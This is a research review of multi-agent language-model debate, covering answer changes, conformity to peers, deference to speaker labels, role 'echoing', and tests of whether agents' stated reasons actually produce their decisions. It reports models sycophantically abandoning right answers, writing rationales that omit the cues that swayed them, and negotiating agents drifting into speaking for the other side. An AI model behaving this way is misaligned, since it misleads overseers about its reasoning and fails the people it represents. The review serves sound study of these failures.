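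Bagal and colleagues argue that a production agent should work from a fixed set of categories. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, this approach reduced the score from 0.765 to 0.104. A detailed marking scheme might similarly make an essay marker more consistent, but it could also lead the marker to repeat the same mistake.

Other tasks show little variation, so the 37% for GPT-4o is not a general rate for language models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on the same 45 coding tasks three times. In 6 of 135 pairwise comparisons (4.4%), a task passed in one run and failed in the other. This measure misses changes in how the model solved a task, because two different programs can both pass. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated calls.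 Even with a peer present, agents in Qian's opinion debates, some of them running on GPT-5.6 models, switched options at only 4 to 5% of turns.

### Do the changes make answers better or worse?

Agents without peers changed their answers in every direction. The top row of this table gives approximate figures derived from the totals Hao and colleagues published for MMLU-Pro. The other rows give their own counts.

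| Type of change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no peers | about 450 | about 730 | about 740 |
| After seeing only peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after reading peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In the reflection control, agents abandoned about 45% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones. Accuracy on the contested questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. Some of that gain could come from sampling a second answer, since a wrong answer that came up by bad luck is unlikely to come up twice, so the gain does not prove that the agents reasoned better the second time.

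An earlier version of the paper reported that 63.6% of strict-conformity changes went from right to wrong. That percentage matches the combined share of the 295 harmful changes and the 316 moves between wrong answers. The current version separates the two and reports that helpful changes were at least as common as harmful ones for all three models, though the estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus are very uncertain.

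### Reasons for a change that might not have happened

The prompts in this experiment asked for reasoning before every answer, so an agent that changed its answer by chance would normally give a reason too. Suppose the essay marker rereads the essay alone, moves from a 4 to a 3 and writes that the rainfall figure has no source. That reason may be correct and fit the marking scheme. On another run, the same marker might overlook the figure, praise the clear argument and keep the 4. A teacher who saw only one of these explanations would think it complete.

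The explanation may still be faithful. The marker may have noticed the rainfall figure by chance and then given a 3 because of it. In that case, the sentence correctly reports how this run reached its mark, but a reader can't tell from it how easily the mark could have been different.

An agent's confidence in its first answer is a weak predictor of whether it will change that answer. Hao and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with each first answer. Agents that later changed their answer with no peers involved had given an average rating of 96.4, compared with 97.4 for those that never changed. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option separated the groups slightly better, at 84.5% and 88.6%, but the values within each group varied far more than the gap between the groups.

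The prompt also made it hard for agents to explain what had been wrong with their first answer, because they no longer had the reasoning behind it. Batra and colleagues show agents their full previous response, which at least makes a proper explanation possible.

### Can a vote average out the instability?

If a group's purpose is to produce one answer, unstable members may not matter much, because random changes in opposite directions could cancel out and leave the majority unchanged. Hao and colleagues' results partly support this, since thousands of individual changes moved the group's accuracy by about one point. Across all 4,900 questions, a single agent was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. After the agents reconsidered the contested questions alone, the vote reached 77.4%. It also reached 77.4% when they read their peers'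 reasoning, but this used 57% more tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and charge for text).

But a vote is stable only when the voters lean clearly one way. If five markers each have a 60% chance of giving an essay a 3 and a 40% chance of giving it a 4, the majority will choose 3 about 68% of the time, so nearly one panel in three would give it a 4. If each had a 90% chance of giving a 3, the majority would choose it 99% of the time. Voting therefore removes most of the noise from easy cases but leaves much of it in close ones, where a pupil is most likely to appeal.

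Voting also works best when the members make their mistakes independently, which copies of one model do not. Batra and colleagues estimate how many independent voters a group of three is worth with the formula

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents in whether they are right. If they are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and the group is worth one voter. With no correlation, it is worth three. After three rounds of reflection without contact, the groups were worth 1.27 to 1.62 voters, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, all three models were down to 1.07.

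In the same experiments, when the majority started out wrong, debate ended in unanimous agreement on that wrong answer 76% of the time with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Keeping the agents apart preserved more of the disagreement that could alert a reader. For example, a teacher who sees independent marks of 4, 3, 3, 4 and 3 knows that the decision was close, but couldn't tell this from a unanimous 3 after discussion.

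## Whom do agents defer to, and what in a message moves them?

When agents disagree, one that has the right answer sometimes gives it up instead of persuading the others. Researchers have measured how often this happens, and have varied who is speaking and what the message contains to find out what makes an agent change its answer.

### When a right answer is on the table

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, look at debates in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right. Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate:

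collapse rate = debates of this kind that do not end with every agent on the right answer / all debates of this kind

A second measure, the negative agreement rate, tracks the debate round by round. Yao and colleagues describe it as how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement. Their formula, however, measures how often no agent is right after a round in which agents disagreed and at least one was right. With two agents, this happens only if the one that was right gives up its answer. With three, an agent can give up a right answer without being counted if another agent still holds it.

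The experiments use two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The agents debate for five rounds. In half of the set-ups, a separate judge model then reads the debate and picks one of the debaters' answers. These are the collapse rates:

| Debaters | MMLU-Pro, no judge | MMLU-Pro, with judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, with judge |
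|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 62.7% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 41.3% |
| Two Llama | 62.1% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 41.2% |
| One of each | 55.3% | 41.6% | 80.4% | 35.5% |
| Three Qwen | 31.7% | 36.4% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 27.5% | 36.8% | 43.3% | 59.1% |

The collapse rate includes debates in which the agents still disagree at the end, so "collapse" is a misleading name for some of these cases. Two agents that never changed their answers would have a collapse rate of 100%, although neither had deferred. This may partly explain why pairs do so badly without a judge, since they have no majority to decide the answer. The rates also cover only contested questions. Across all two-agent debates on MMLU-Pro, about one in ten started with an agent giving the right answer and failed to end in agreement on it.

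Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score agents from 0 to 100 for sycophancy, or excessive agreement. On CommonsenseQA, these scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the negative agreement rate. Some of that correlation comes from the scoring prompt, which defines sycophancy partly as changing a response to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one is therefore likely to get a high score.

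Yao and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the agents' instructions. They wrote eight versions, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy. With two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy varied only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and was lowest when both were peacemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, in debates between Llama and Qwen on MMLU-Pro. Instructions to be agreeable therefore do some harm, but they make less difference than the number of agents. The same instructions had little effect on the judge.

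### Changes in the wrong direction

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three agents with unequal abilities. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model, followed by Llama-3.1-8B and then Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions per task, debated for two rounds and voted, and the researchers repeated this five times.

On CommonsenseQA, the vote after debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers in all ten combinations of models. On MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro, it was less accurate in seven of the ten. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, six of the ten groups improved. Many of the differences are only a point or two, within the margin of error.

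Across all tasks combined, agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, but this does not always happen in debate. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, changes that met their definition of strict conformity were at least as likely to help as to harm.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents were more likely to abandon a right answer when fewer peers shared it. Deference would produce this pattern, but so would uncertainty, because fewer peers probably share an agent's answer on questions it finds hard. They report no control in which agents reconsidered their answers without seeing their peers' responses, so some of the changes from right to wrong might have happened anyway.

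Wynn and colleagues then tried to make accuracy matter more than agreement. They told each agent that it would score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total. Harmful changes did not become significantly rarer, and often became more common. One possible reason is that the agents were already trying to be right but could not tell which argument was better. Another is that the promise of hypothetical points is too weak to override a habit from training.

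### Escaping a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested agents on logic puzzles in which every character is a knight, a knave or a spy. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies can do either. The agents, usually three, each start by assigning a role to every character. They then discuss the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every agent decides whether to change its answer for that character.

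Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority did so 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% in one of the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite teams.

Wu and colleagues conclude that majority pressure suppresses independent correction. That may well be true, but these agents had made the same mistake as the majority, and a weak model might have missed it even when working alone. Agents in the minority were better at keeping right answers than at correcting wrong ones, so reluctance to give up a first answer also seems to play a part.

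Debate still helped these groups. The share of four-character puzzles they solved completely rose from 17.3% on their first answers to 69.3% at the end, and on eight-character puzzles it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Some of this improvement probably came from working through the puzzle one character at a time, which an agent could also do alone.

The quality of the arguments mattered too. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments for soundness. Agents that acted on highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 55% for those that did not, apart from one model. The link may be partly circular, since a rater that can solve the puzzle will tend to rate arguments for the right answer more highly. Even so, the result suggests that deferring to a peer is often correct, provided the agent can recognise a good argument.

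### Is the statement correct, or is the speaker correct?

In a debate, every claim comes from a speaker. *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) uses paired prompts to test how much the speaker matters. In one example, someone has published a friend's private details online, and the advice is "Just block and ignore him." The first prompt presents this as the correct answer to a request for help and asks, "Is this statement correct?" GPT-4o-mini answers no, because the friend should document and report what happened. In the second prompt, Speaker 1 asks for help, Speaker 2 gives the same advice, and the question is "Is Speaker 2 correct?" GPT-4o-mini answers yes.

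Rabbani and colleagues run both prompts with a right answer and a wrong answer to each question. This matters because a model that simply agrees more with speakers will accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two effects can cancel out in its average accuracy. Their Dialogic Deference Score captures the shift:

score = change in accuracy on right answers − change in accuracy on wrong answers

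Each change is the accuracy when judging a speaker minus the accuracy when judging a statement. Their worked example goes like this:

| | Judging the statement | Judging the speaker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| Wrong answers | 80% | 65% | −15 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The score is 15 − (−15) = +30, although average accuracy has not changed. A positive score indicates deference to speakers, and a negative score indicates scepticism.

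Across 3,244 items, the scores were +33.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, +29.5 for Gemma-3-12B, +9.0 for GPT-4o-mini and −1.1 for GPT-4o. Average accuracy changed by about two points or less. GPT-4o scored −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on personal disputes, so a near-neutral average score can hide opposite shifts, just as average accuracy does.

The personal disputes came from a Reddit forum where people post conversations and ask whether they are overreacting. All four models scored highest on these 280 cases, but the answers counted as correct are questionable. Rabbani and colleagues took the most popular reply as the verdict on the person who posted and assumed that the opposite was true of the other person, even though both people in a quarrel can overreact.

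The two prompts also differ in strictness, not just in the presence of a speaker. Calling a statement *the* correct answer sets a stricter standard than calling a speaker correct. A model could reasonably reject "digging" as the correct answer to what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, yet accept that a person who says it is broadly right.

A follow-up experiment avoids this problem by keeping the conversation the same and changing only the speakers' labels. With GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the deference score was 28.0 when the speakers were called "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Names that suggested a different gender or ethnicity changed the score by about five points at most. Labelling the speaker being judged as "User" raised it by 1.5 points, while labelling it "LLM" (large language model) lowered it by 16.2. The score was still positive,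 at about 12, so the model deferred less to another model but did not become sceptical of it overall.

### The explanations behind the different verdicts

The models also explained their verdicts. Rabbani and colleagues collected 2,414 cases in which a model gave different verdicts in the two prompts, for example by judging a statement correctly but getting the matching speaker wrong. They call these cases flips, but the model answered each prompt separately and never saw its other verdict, so they are not reversals in a conversation. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, sorted the explanations by type of failure.

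The model moved towards agreeing with the speaker in 1,911 of the cases. About 30% of these moves involved incoherent reasoning, and 27% involved social framing, in which the model called the speaker's feelings or behaviour understandable without assessing the claim. In another 10%, the model accepted the claim just because a speaker had made it. Of the 503 moves towards disagreement, 41% involved incoherent reasoning, 33% reasoning errors and only 8% social framing.

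Some of the incoherence is visible within a single explanation. When a speaker said that humans have 24 ribs, GPT-4o-mini answered that the speaker was incorrect "because humans have 24 ribs", adding that the phrasing might imply a misunderstanding. The contradiction on the archaeologist question is visible only when two transcripts are compared. When judging the statement, the model called "digging" overly simplistic and mentioned research, analysis and documentation. When judging the speaker, it wrote that the answer was correct because digging is a primary activity of archaeologists. The second explanation is easy to follow, but it omits the serious objection the model raised when judging the statement.

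### Can training or instructions remove the deference?

Rabbani and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. Two changed the prompt, one by telling the model to be honest and the other by describing the speakers as AI agents. The other two retrained the model on examples. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce the right verdict, and direct preference optimisation trained it to prefer the right verdict to a wrong one.

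| Remedy | Accuracy, nine benchmarks | Deference score, nine benchmarks | Deference score with the Reddit disputes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | +33.8 | +37.3 |
| "Be honest" prompt | 58.8% | +10.4 | +15.9 |
| Speakers described as AI agents | 58.7% | +23.5 | +26.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.2% | +9.7 | +22.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 77.4% | +23.8 | +35.2 |

Fine-tuning did best on the benchmarks but failed on the Reddit disputes, where both fine-tuned models agreed with every speaker. Fine-tuning and the honesty prompt also made the model too sceptical in three of the nine benchmark subjects. The researchers applied the remedies only when the model judged speakers, and compared the results with its original verdicts on statements. A lower score may therefore mean only that the model now disagrees more often in general, not that it has stopped treating speakers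 and statements differently.

### Peers from the agent's own group

Peers' group labels can affect whether a model defers to them, even when the labels are meaningless. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models scripted answers from seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. They measured conformity as the share of trials in which a model switched from the answer it had given alone to the peers' wrong one. Without group labels, this happened in 13.3% of trials.

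They then told each model that it belonged to a group. The groups were "Blue" and "Green" in one version, AI assistants and humans in another, and model families in a third. Averaged over all three, conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from the other group. The colour labels produced the biggest drop, to 4.2%, although they carry no information about who is likely to be right.

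In the same kind of experiment with people, Solomon Asch found in 1951 that one dissenter who gives the right answer greatly reduces conformity. Soffer and colleagues added such an ally:

| Group of the wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When a right answer came from the other group, models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. Adding a dissenting agent to a system that combines models from several vendors can therefore backfire if the other agents can see where it comes from.

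These results all come from models that had to answer immediately. When the models could reason first, conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Most of the group effects also disappeared. Conformity was 8.1% with the model's own group and 5.6% with the other, and neither differed significantly from 6.7%. Because the peers were always wrong, the experiment does not show whether reasoning also makes a model resist peers who are right, but Soffer and colleagues cite other work that found it does.

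Labels that suggested trustworthiness had a larger effect than group labels. Among models that answered straight away, conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the peers who gave wrong answers as "safety-aligned", and fell to 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned. Safety alignment has little to do with knowing the answer to a science question, and the prompt gave no proof that the label was true.

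The results on deference to humans and machines seem to conflict. In *DialDefer*, GPT-4o-mini deferred less to a speaker labelled as a language model. In the group experiments, models followed a wrong majority of AI assistants in 17.4% of trials and a wrong majority of humans in 11.8%. But GPT-4o-mini judged two speakers from outside the conversation, while the other models were participants whose prompts identified them as AI assistants. A label's effect may depend on whether it makes the peer seem like the model's own kind, but this is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models.

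### What a stated reason changes

The content of a message is harder to study than its source, because a persuasive argument usually comes with a different answer. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) solves this by keeping the answer and the evidence fixed and changing only the reasons. One agent answers a question from a set of documents and writes a rationale. Another agent, the verifier, receives the documents, the answer and the rationale, then gives its own final answer and decides whether the evidence supports the answer.

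They tested this on 400 questions that require combining facts from several documents, mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles. For each question they prepared four versions of the message: the original rationale, a harmless rewording, a version with a key name, date or relation swapped for a wrong one, and a version that implied a different answer. They also tested a condition in which the verifier received no rationale.

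Passing on the original rationale barely affected whether the final answer was right. Compared with no rationale, accuracy rose by half a point on one set of questions and fell by one point on each of the other two. Changing the rationale had a much larger effect on whether the verifier considered the answer supported. The ranges below cover the three sets of questions:

| Change to the rationale | Support verdict changed, ordinary prompt | Support verdict changed, prompt to check the rationale |
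|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 0–2.5% | 1–4% |
| Wrong name, date or relation | 10–17.5% | 34–55% |
| Implies a different answer | 14–22% | 35–51% |

With the checking prompt, the verifier's final answer changed in only 2 to 30% of the corrupted cases. Repeating the prompt with the original rationale changed the support verdict in 1.5% of cases, so chance explains very little of the effect.

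Rejecting an answer that comes with a false reason is not always a mistake. In the essay case, suppose a verifier receives a mark of 3 with the reason that the rainfall figure has no source. If that figure has a source but another does not, the mark is right and the reason is wrong. A verifier that can give only one verdict must either approve the false reason or reject the right mark. Zhang and Wu confirmed this problem by asking for separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale for one set of questions. When they swapped a name or date in the rationale, the verifier still considered the answer supported 90% of the time but accepted the rationale only 12% of the time.

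Accepting a bad reason is the more worrying error. Zhang and Wu checked 42 corrupted rationales by hand and found that the verifier had still approved the output in 16 cases. In 13 others, it had rejected a correct answer because of the rationale. A separate human reviewer, who did not know the verifier's decisions, rejected or doubted nine of ten corrupted rationales that it had approved. Rationales can also be wrong without tampering, and 11 of 100 ordinary ones contained claims that the evidence did not support.

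By contrast, when a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family was the verifier, corrupted rationales changed its support verdict in only 2 to 8% of cases, perhaps because it worked out the answer from the documents and paid little attention to the message. That protects it from bad reasons, but it may also miss an error in a rationale that a person will later rely on.

The verifier in these tests had not given an earlier answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested models that had, although the challenge came from a user rather than a peer agent. The study paired a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with a conflicting answer from another model. In one condition, the model saw both side by side and chose between them. In another, the conflicting answer came as a user's reply to the model's own. Models were more likely to accept the same argument when it came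 as a reply.

Kim and Khashabi also varied whether the reply contained the other model's full reasoning, half of it or only the answer. Detailed reasoning made models more likely to give way, even when it led to a wrong answer. Yet casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" were more persuasive than formal critiques, despite offering little or no justification. So a model can change its answer because an argument is long or because a remark sounds like a person disagreeing, without necessarily finding a fault in its first answer.

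### Agents that forget their role

Most of these experiments last only a few rounds. In longer conversations, an agent can abandon its assigned role and begin to mirror its partner, which researchers call echoing. For instance, an agent buying for a customer might start to speak as if it were the seller. This goes further than deferring on one question, because nobody in the conversation is left to defend the customer's interests.

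In more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, most of them commercial transactions, echoing rates reached 70% for some combinations of model and task. Echoing tended to appear once agents had taken seven or more turns. Advanced reasoning models still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, and giving them more reasoning effort did not reduce echoing. In the group experiments, by contrast, reasoning before a single answer halved conformity. More reasoning may not help an agent that has lost track of its own role.

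Requiring agents to use a structured response at certain points reduced echoing to 9%. Human negotiators rarely need to be reminded of their role, because they know who is paying them. A language model has only the text of the conversation to rely on, and the instructions that define its role make up less and less of that text as the conversation grows.

### When an agent should defer

Teams of agents can also defer too little. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini alone answered 82.6% of the MMLU questions correctly. A team of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents scored 65.8% by voting on their first answers and 58.8% after debate. The team would have done far better by always adopting GPT-4o-mini's answer, but the vote gave every agent equal weight. On the maths problems, by contrast, debate improved the score of a team of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents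 from 88.4% to 92.8%, close to GPT-4o-mini's 93.2% alone. Worked solutions in maths are easier to check, which may have helped the weaker agents recognise when the strong one was right.

Nobody told these agents which of them was strongest, so they had to judge from the arguments. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak agents cannot always recognise good reasoning. On the eight-character logic puzzles, when GPT-5 mini supplied a high-quality argument, its teammates reached the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini supplied one. The comparison is not clean, however, because the group of teammates is weaker when it excludes the strongest agent.

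Simple arithmetic shows when an agent should defer even without understanding the argument. Suppose the essay deserves either a 3 or a 4, each equally likely in advance, and three markers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The first marker gives a 4 and the others give a 3. The probability of this pattern is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 if the right mark is 3, and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063 if it is 4. The chance that 3 is right is therefore

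0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 70%,

and the first marker should change its mark.

If the other two markers always make the same mistakes, they count as one marker, so the chance that 3 is right falls to 50% and there is no longer a reason to defer. This is a risk with copies of one model, whose errors Batra and colleagues found to be strongly correlated.

If the first marker is instead right 90% of the time, and its two peers are still each independently right 70% of the time, its 4 has a 62% chance of being right. The two peers should then defer to it, even though they are the majority.

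Deference is reasonable when an agent cannot settle the matter by checking the evidence itself, and the others either have a better record or include several who reached the same answer independently. Agents in these experiments seldom had any of the information they needed to judge this. They saw how many peers disagreed with them, and sometimes a label that anyone could have written. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgement before it sees the others' and giving weight to evidence on the task rather than to claimed credentials.

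An agent that defers for good reasons can state them. The first marker could write, "I gave a 4, but the other two have matched the teacher's marks more often than I have, so I am adopting their 3." The teacher can check that record, and knows that the change doesn't reflect a new argument about the essay.

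## Do the reasons an agent writes produce its change of position?

A marker may change a mark and cite the other markers' better record as the reason. Even if that record is accurate, the teacher doesn't know whether it is why the mark changed. To test this with language-model agents, researchers interrupt an agent before it writes any reasons and make it answer at once. If that answer matches the one the agent gives after writing its reasons, the agent did not need to write them to reach it.

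### Forcing an early answer

This method grew out of two papers from 2023. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models prompts with added text suggesting a particular answer. The suggestion shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues often found no effect.

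Batra and colleagues apply the test to debates on 2,400 questions, a third of them on knowledge and reasoning, a third on moral judgement and a third on safety. They let each debate run as normal and pick out every response in which an agent changed its answer. They then rebuild the agent's input for that turn, add part of the reasoning the agent then wrote, followed by the opening words of a final answer, and record which option is most likely to come next. They repeat this with different amounts of the reasoning, from none to all of it.

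In the essay case, the program would stop the first marker after it received the other markers' comments, supply the words "My mark is", and check whether the most likely next word was "3".

The table gives the share of changed answers that matched the answer the agent gave when forced to respond before it had written anything. The last column compares the two conditions only on questions where agents changed their answers in both.

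| Model | Debate | Reflection control | Average gap on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

When agents reconsidered alone, most changes became predictable only after they had started writing. After reading peers, about half to two-thirds were predictable beforehand. Batra and colleagues conclude that in many debate turns the agent's reasoning elaborates a decision it has already made.

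In the remaining third to half of the changes in debate, the forced answer did not yet match the agent's real answer, so the written reasoning may have mattered. The test also records only the most likely option. An agent that leans slightly towards a 3 counts the same as one that is almost certain to give it, so the reasoning could still have turned a weak preference into a firm one. Even with all of the reasoning in place, the forced answer matched the real one only 87 to 98% of the time, so it is an imperfect measure.

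### Filler and borrowed reasoning

An agent forced to answer straight after its peers' messages might favour the peers only because their text is recent. Batra and colleagues checked this on Qwen by inserting neutral filler, the sentence "Let me work through this carefully" repeated to the length of the original reasoning. The gap between debate and reflection hardly changed: for the same responses, it was 47.3 points with filler and 43.0 without.

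A second control inserted reasoning that the model had written for another question on a similar subject, and the gap shrank to 4.6 points. The researchers take this as evidence that text which merely looks like reasoning does not preserve the effect, but most of the shrinkage came from the reflection control, where the share of matches rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. In debate the share fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%, so more than half of the changes were still predictable after irrelevant reasoning.

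It is unclear why the reflection figure rose. A long passage about something else may weaken the influence of the agent's old answer, making the agent more likely to give the alternative. If so, the low reflection figures in the main test are partly due to that influence, and the gap overstates how much sooner agents decide when they have peers.

### A decision made while reading

An agent's explanation can be faithful even if the agent changed its position before writing anything. Suppose the second marker points out that the rainfall figure has no source, and the first marker is ready to give a 3 as soon as it reads this. It then writes, "The rainfall figure has no source." This sentence correctly reports the argument that changed the marker's position, although writing it did not produce the change. The forced-answer test would give the same result if the marker had merely followed the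 other two marks.

To separate these cases, the experimenter has to change the peers' message. Batra and colleagues compared messages that contained only the peers' answers with messages that contained only their reasoning. They measured each message's effect on

*m* = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*),

where *p*(*X*) is the probability of the agent's old answer and *p*(*Y*) that of the peer's. If *m* rises by 1, the odds of the peer's answer over the old one increase about 2.7 times.

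On Qwen, answers alone raised *m* by 0.59 and reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, which multiplied the odds by 1.8 and 3.7 respectively. Reasoning therefore accounted for 1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31) = 69% of the combined effect. Its share was 60% on Gemma, and 66% to 70% for all three models on questions about values.

This result makes it unlikely that most changes come from agents simply counting their peers' answers, but it probably overstates the effect of argument. The researchers removed only the line that states the peer's final answer, so the "reasoning only" message usually still reveals which option the peer favours.

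### Influences an agent may not report

The same text also has a different effect depending on whose it is said to be. Batra and colleagues swapped the agent's previous response with a disagreeing peer's but left the labels in place, so that the peer's text was labelled as the agent's own and the agent's text as the peer's. The model moved towards the text labelled as its own, by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed *m* by at most about 0.03.

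Another experiment described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. These are the changes in *m*:

| Description of the peer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of member of the public | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Strong record instead of poor record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
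| Professor with a poor record, compared with no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

All three models gave more weight to the record than to the title, which is sensible if the record is true. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. But the models' only evidence for the titles and records was what the experimenters told them, and a faithful rationale would mention the label.

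In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, the rate at which agents referred to their peers at all stayed at about a fifth on Qwen and rose from 39% to 60% on Llama. The paper does not report how often the agents' rationales mentioned a peer's record. The reported rates also include responses in which nothing changed, so they cannot show how many influenced agents failed to mention the influence.

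Researchers can look inside an open-weight model instead of relying on its text, but they can misjudge which information affects its answer. A simple classifier could usually tell from Qwen's internal state whether the peer was described as a professor, yet this description hardly affected the answer. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook information that a model uses. Blocking the attention connections through which a model draws on earlier text eliminated the peers' influence on Llama and Gemma, but a fifth of it remained on Qwen, which also carries information forward in another way.

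### Nearly the same reasons for opposite answers

If reasons produce answers, opposite answers should come with noticeably different reasons. Jeripity Venkata tested this with 200 factual questions, each paired with a document that gives a wrong answer. The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the last two with and without their separate thinking step.

The comparison uses the more obscure facts. In one condition, the model answers the question, then sees a source that contradicts it and reasons again. In the other, the prompt tells it to rely on its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other. A program scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were:

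| Pieces of reasoning compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

One question asks for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document calls a politician. In both of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one it concluded that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and in the other it rejected the document's claim. The recalled facts support rejecting the claim much better, so a reader could catch the problem in this case.

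The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look. They mainly measure whether two texts cover the same subject, so "he is a politician" scores as very similar to "he is not a politician". Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, so that wording copied from the prompts would not affect the scores. But those phrases may have indicated which source the model relied on.

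GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. In the pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, it cited specific facts under one prompt and said under the other that it had no specific knowledge. Most of the other models had ten or fewer pairs, too few to rule out a similar but smaller effect.

The hidden chain of thought may contain more than the message. For three reasoning models, the thinking text differed more between opposite answers (similarity score 0.709) than the visible response did (0.787), though nearly all of that gap came from Gemini. Jeripity Venkata also cites a study of twelve reasoning models that acknowledged an influential cue 87.5% of the time in their thinking text but only 28.6% of the time in their output.

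He concludes that readers should pay attention to a model's stated confidence rather than its argument. The evidence for this advice is weak. On obscure facts, confidence was higher when the model had known the right answer, but the correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

### Cues that models follow without mentioning

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, returned to the method of Turpin and colleagues with 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each multiple-choice question contained a hint that pointed to a wrong option. A program then recorded whether the model chose that option and whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Part of the study compared different kinds of hint, with 110 trials for each:

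| Hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A user who is usually correct believes it | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| A textbook gives it | 40.9% | 71.8% |
| An expert marked it | 14.5% | 56.4% |
| 87% of respondents selected it | 9.1% | 54.5% |

Mehta considers the user's belief the most dangerous hint because models followed it more often than they mentioned it. But the difference, about 50 trials against 48, is far too small to mean much. Both figures also cover all the trials, so some mentions may come from models that noticed the hint and rejected it. The comparison with the textbook hint is more convincing, because models followed both hints about equally often but mentioned the textbook much more.

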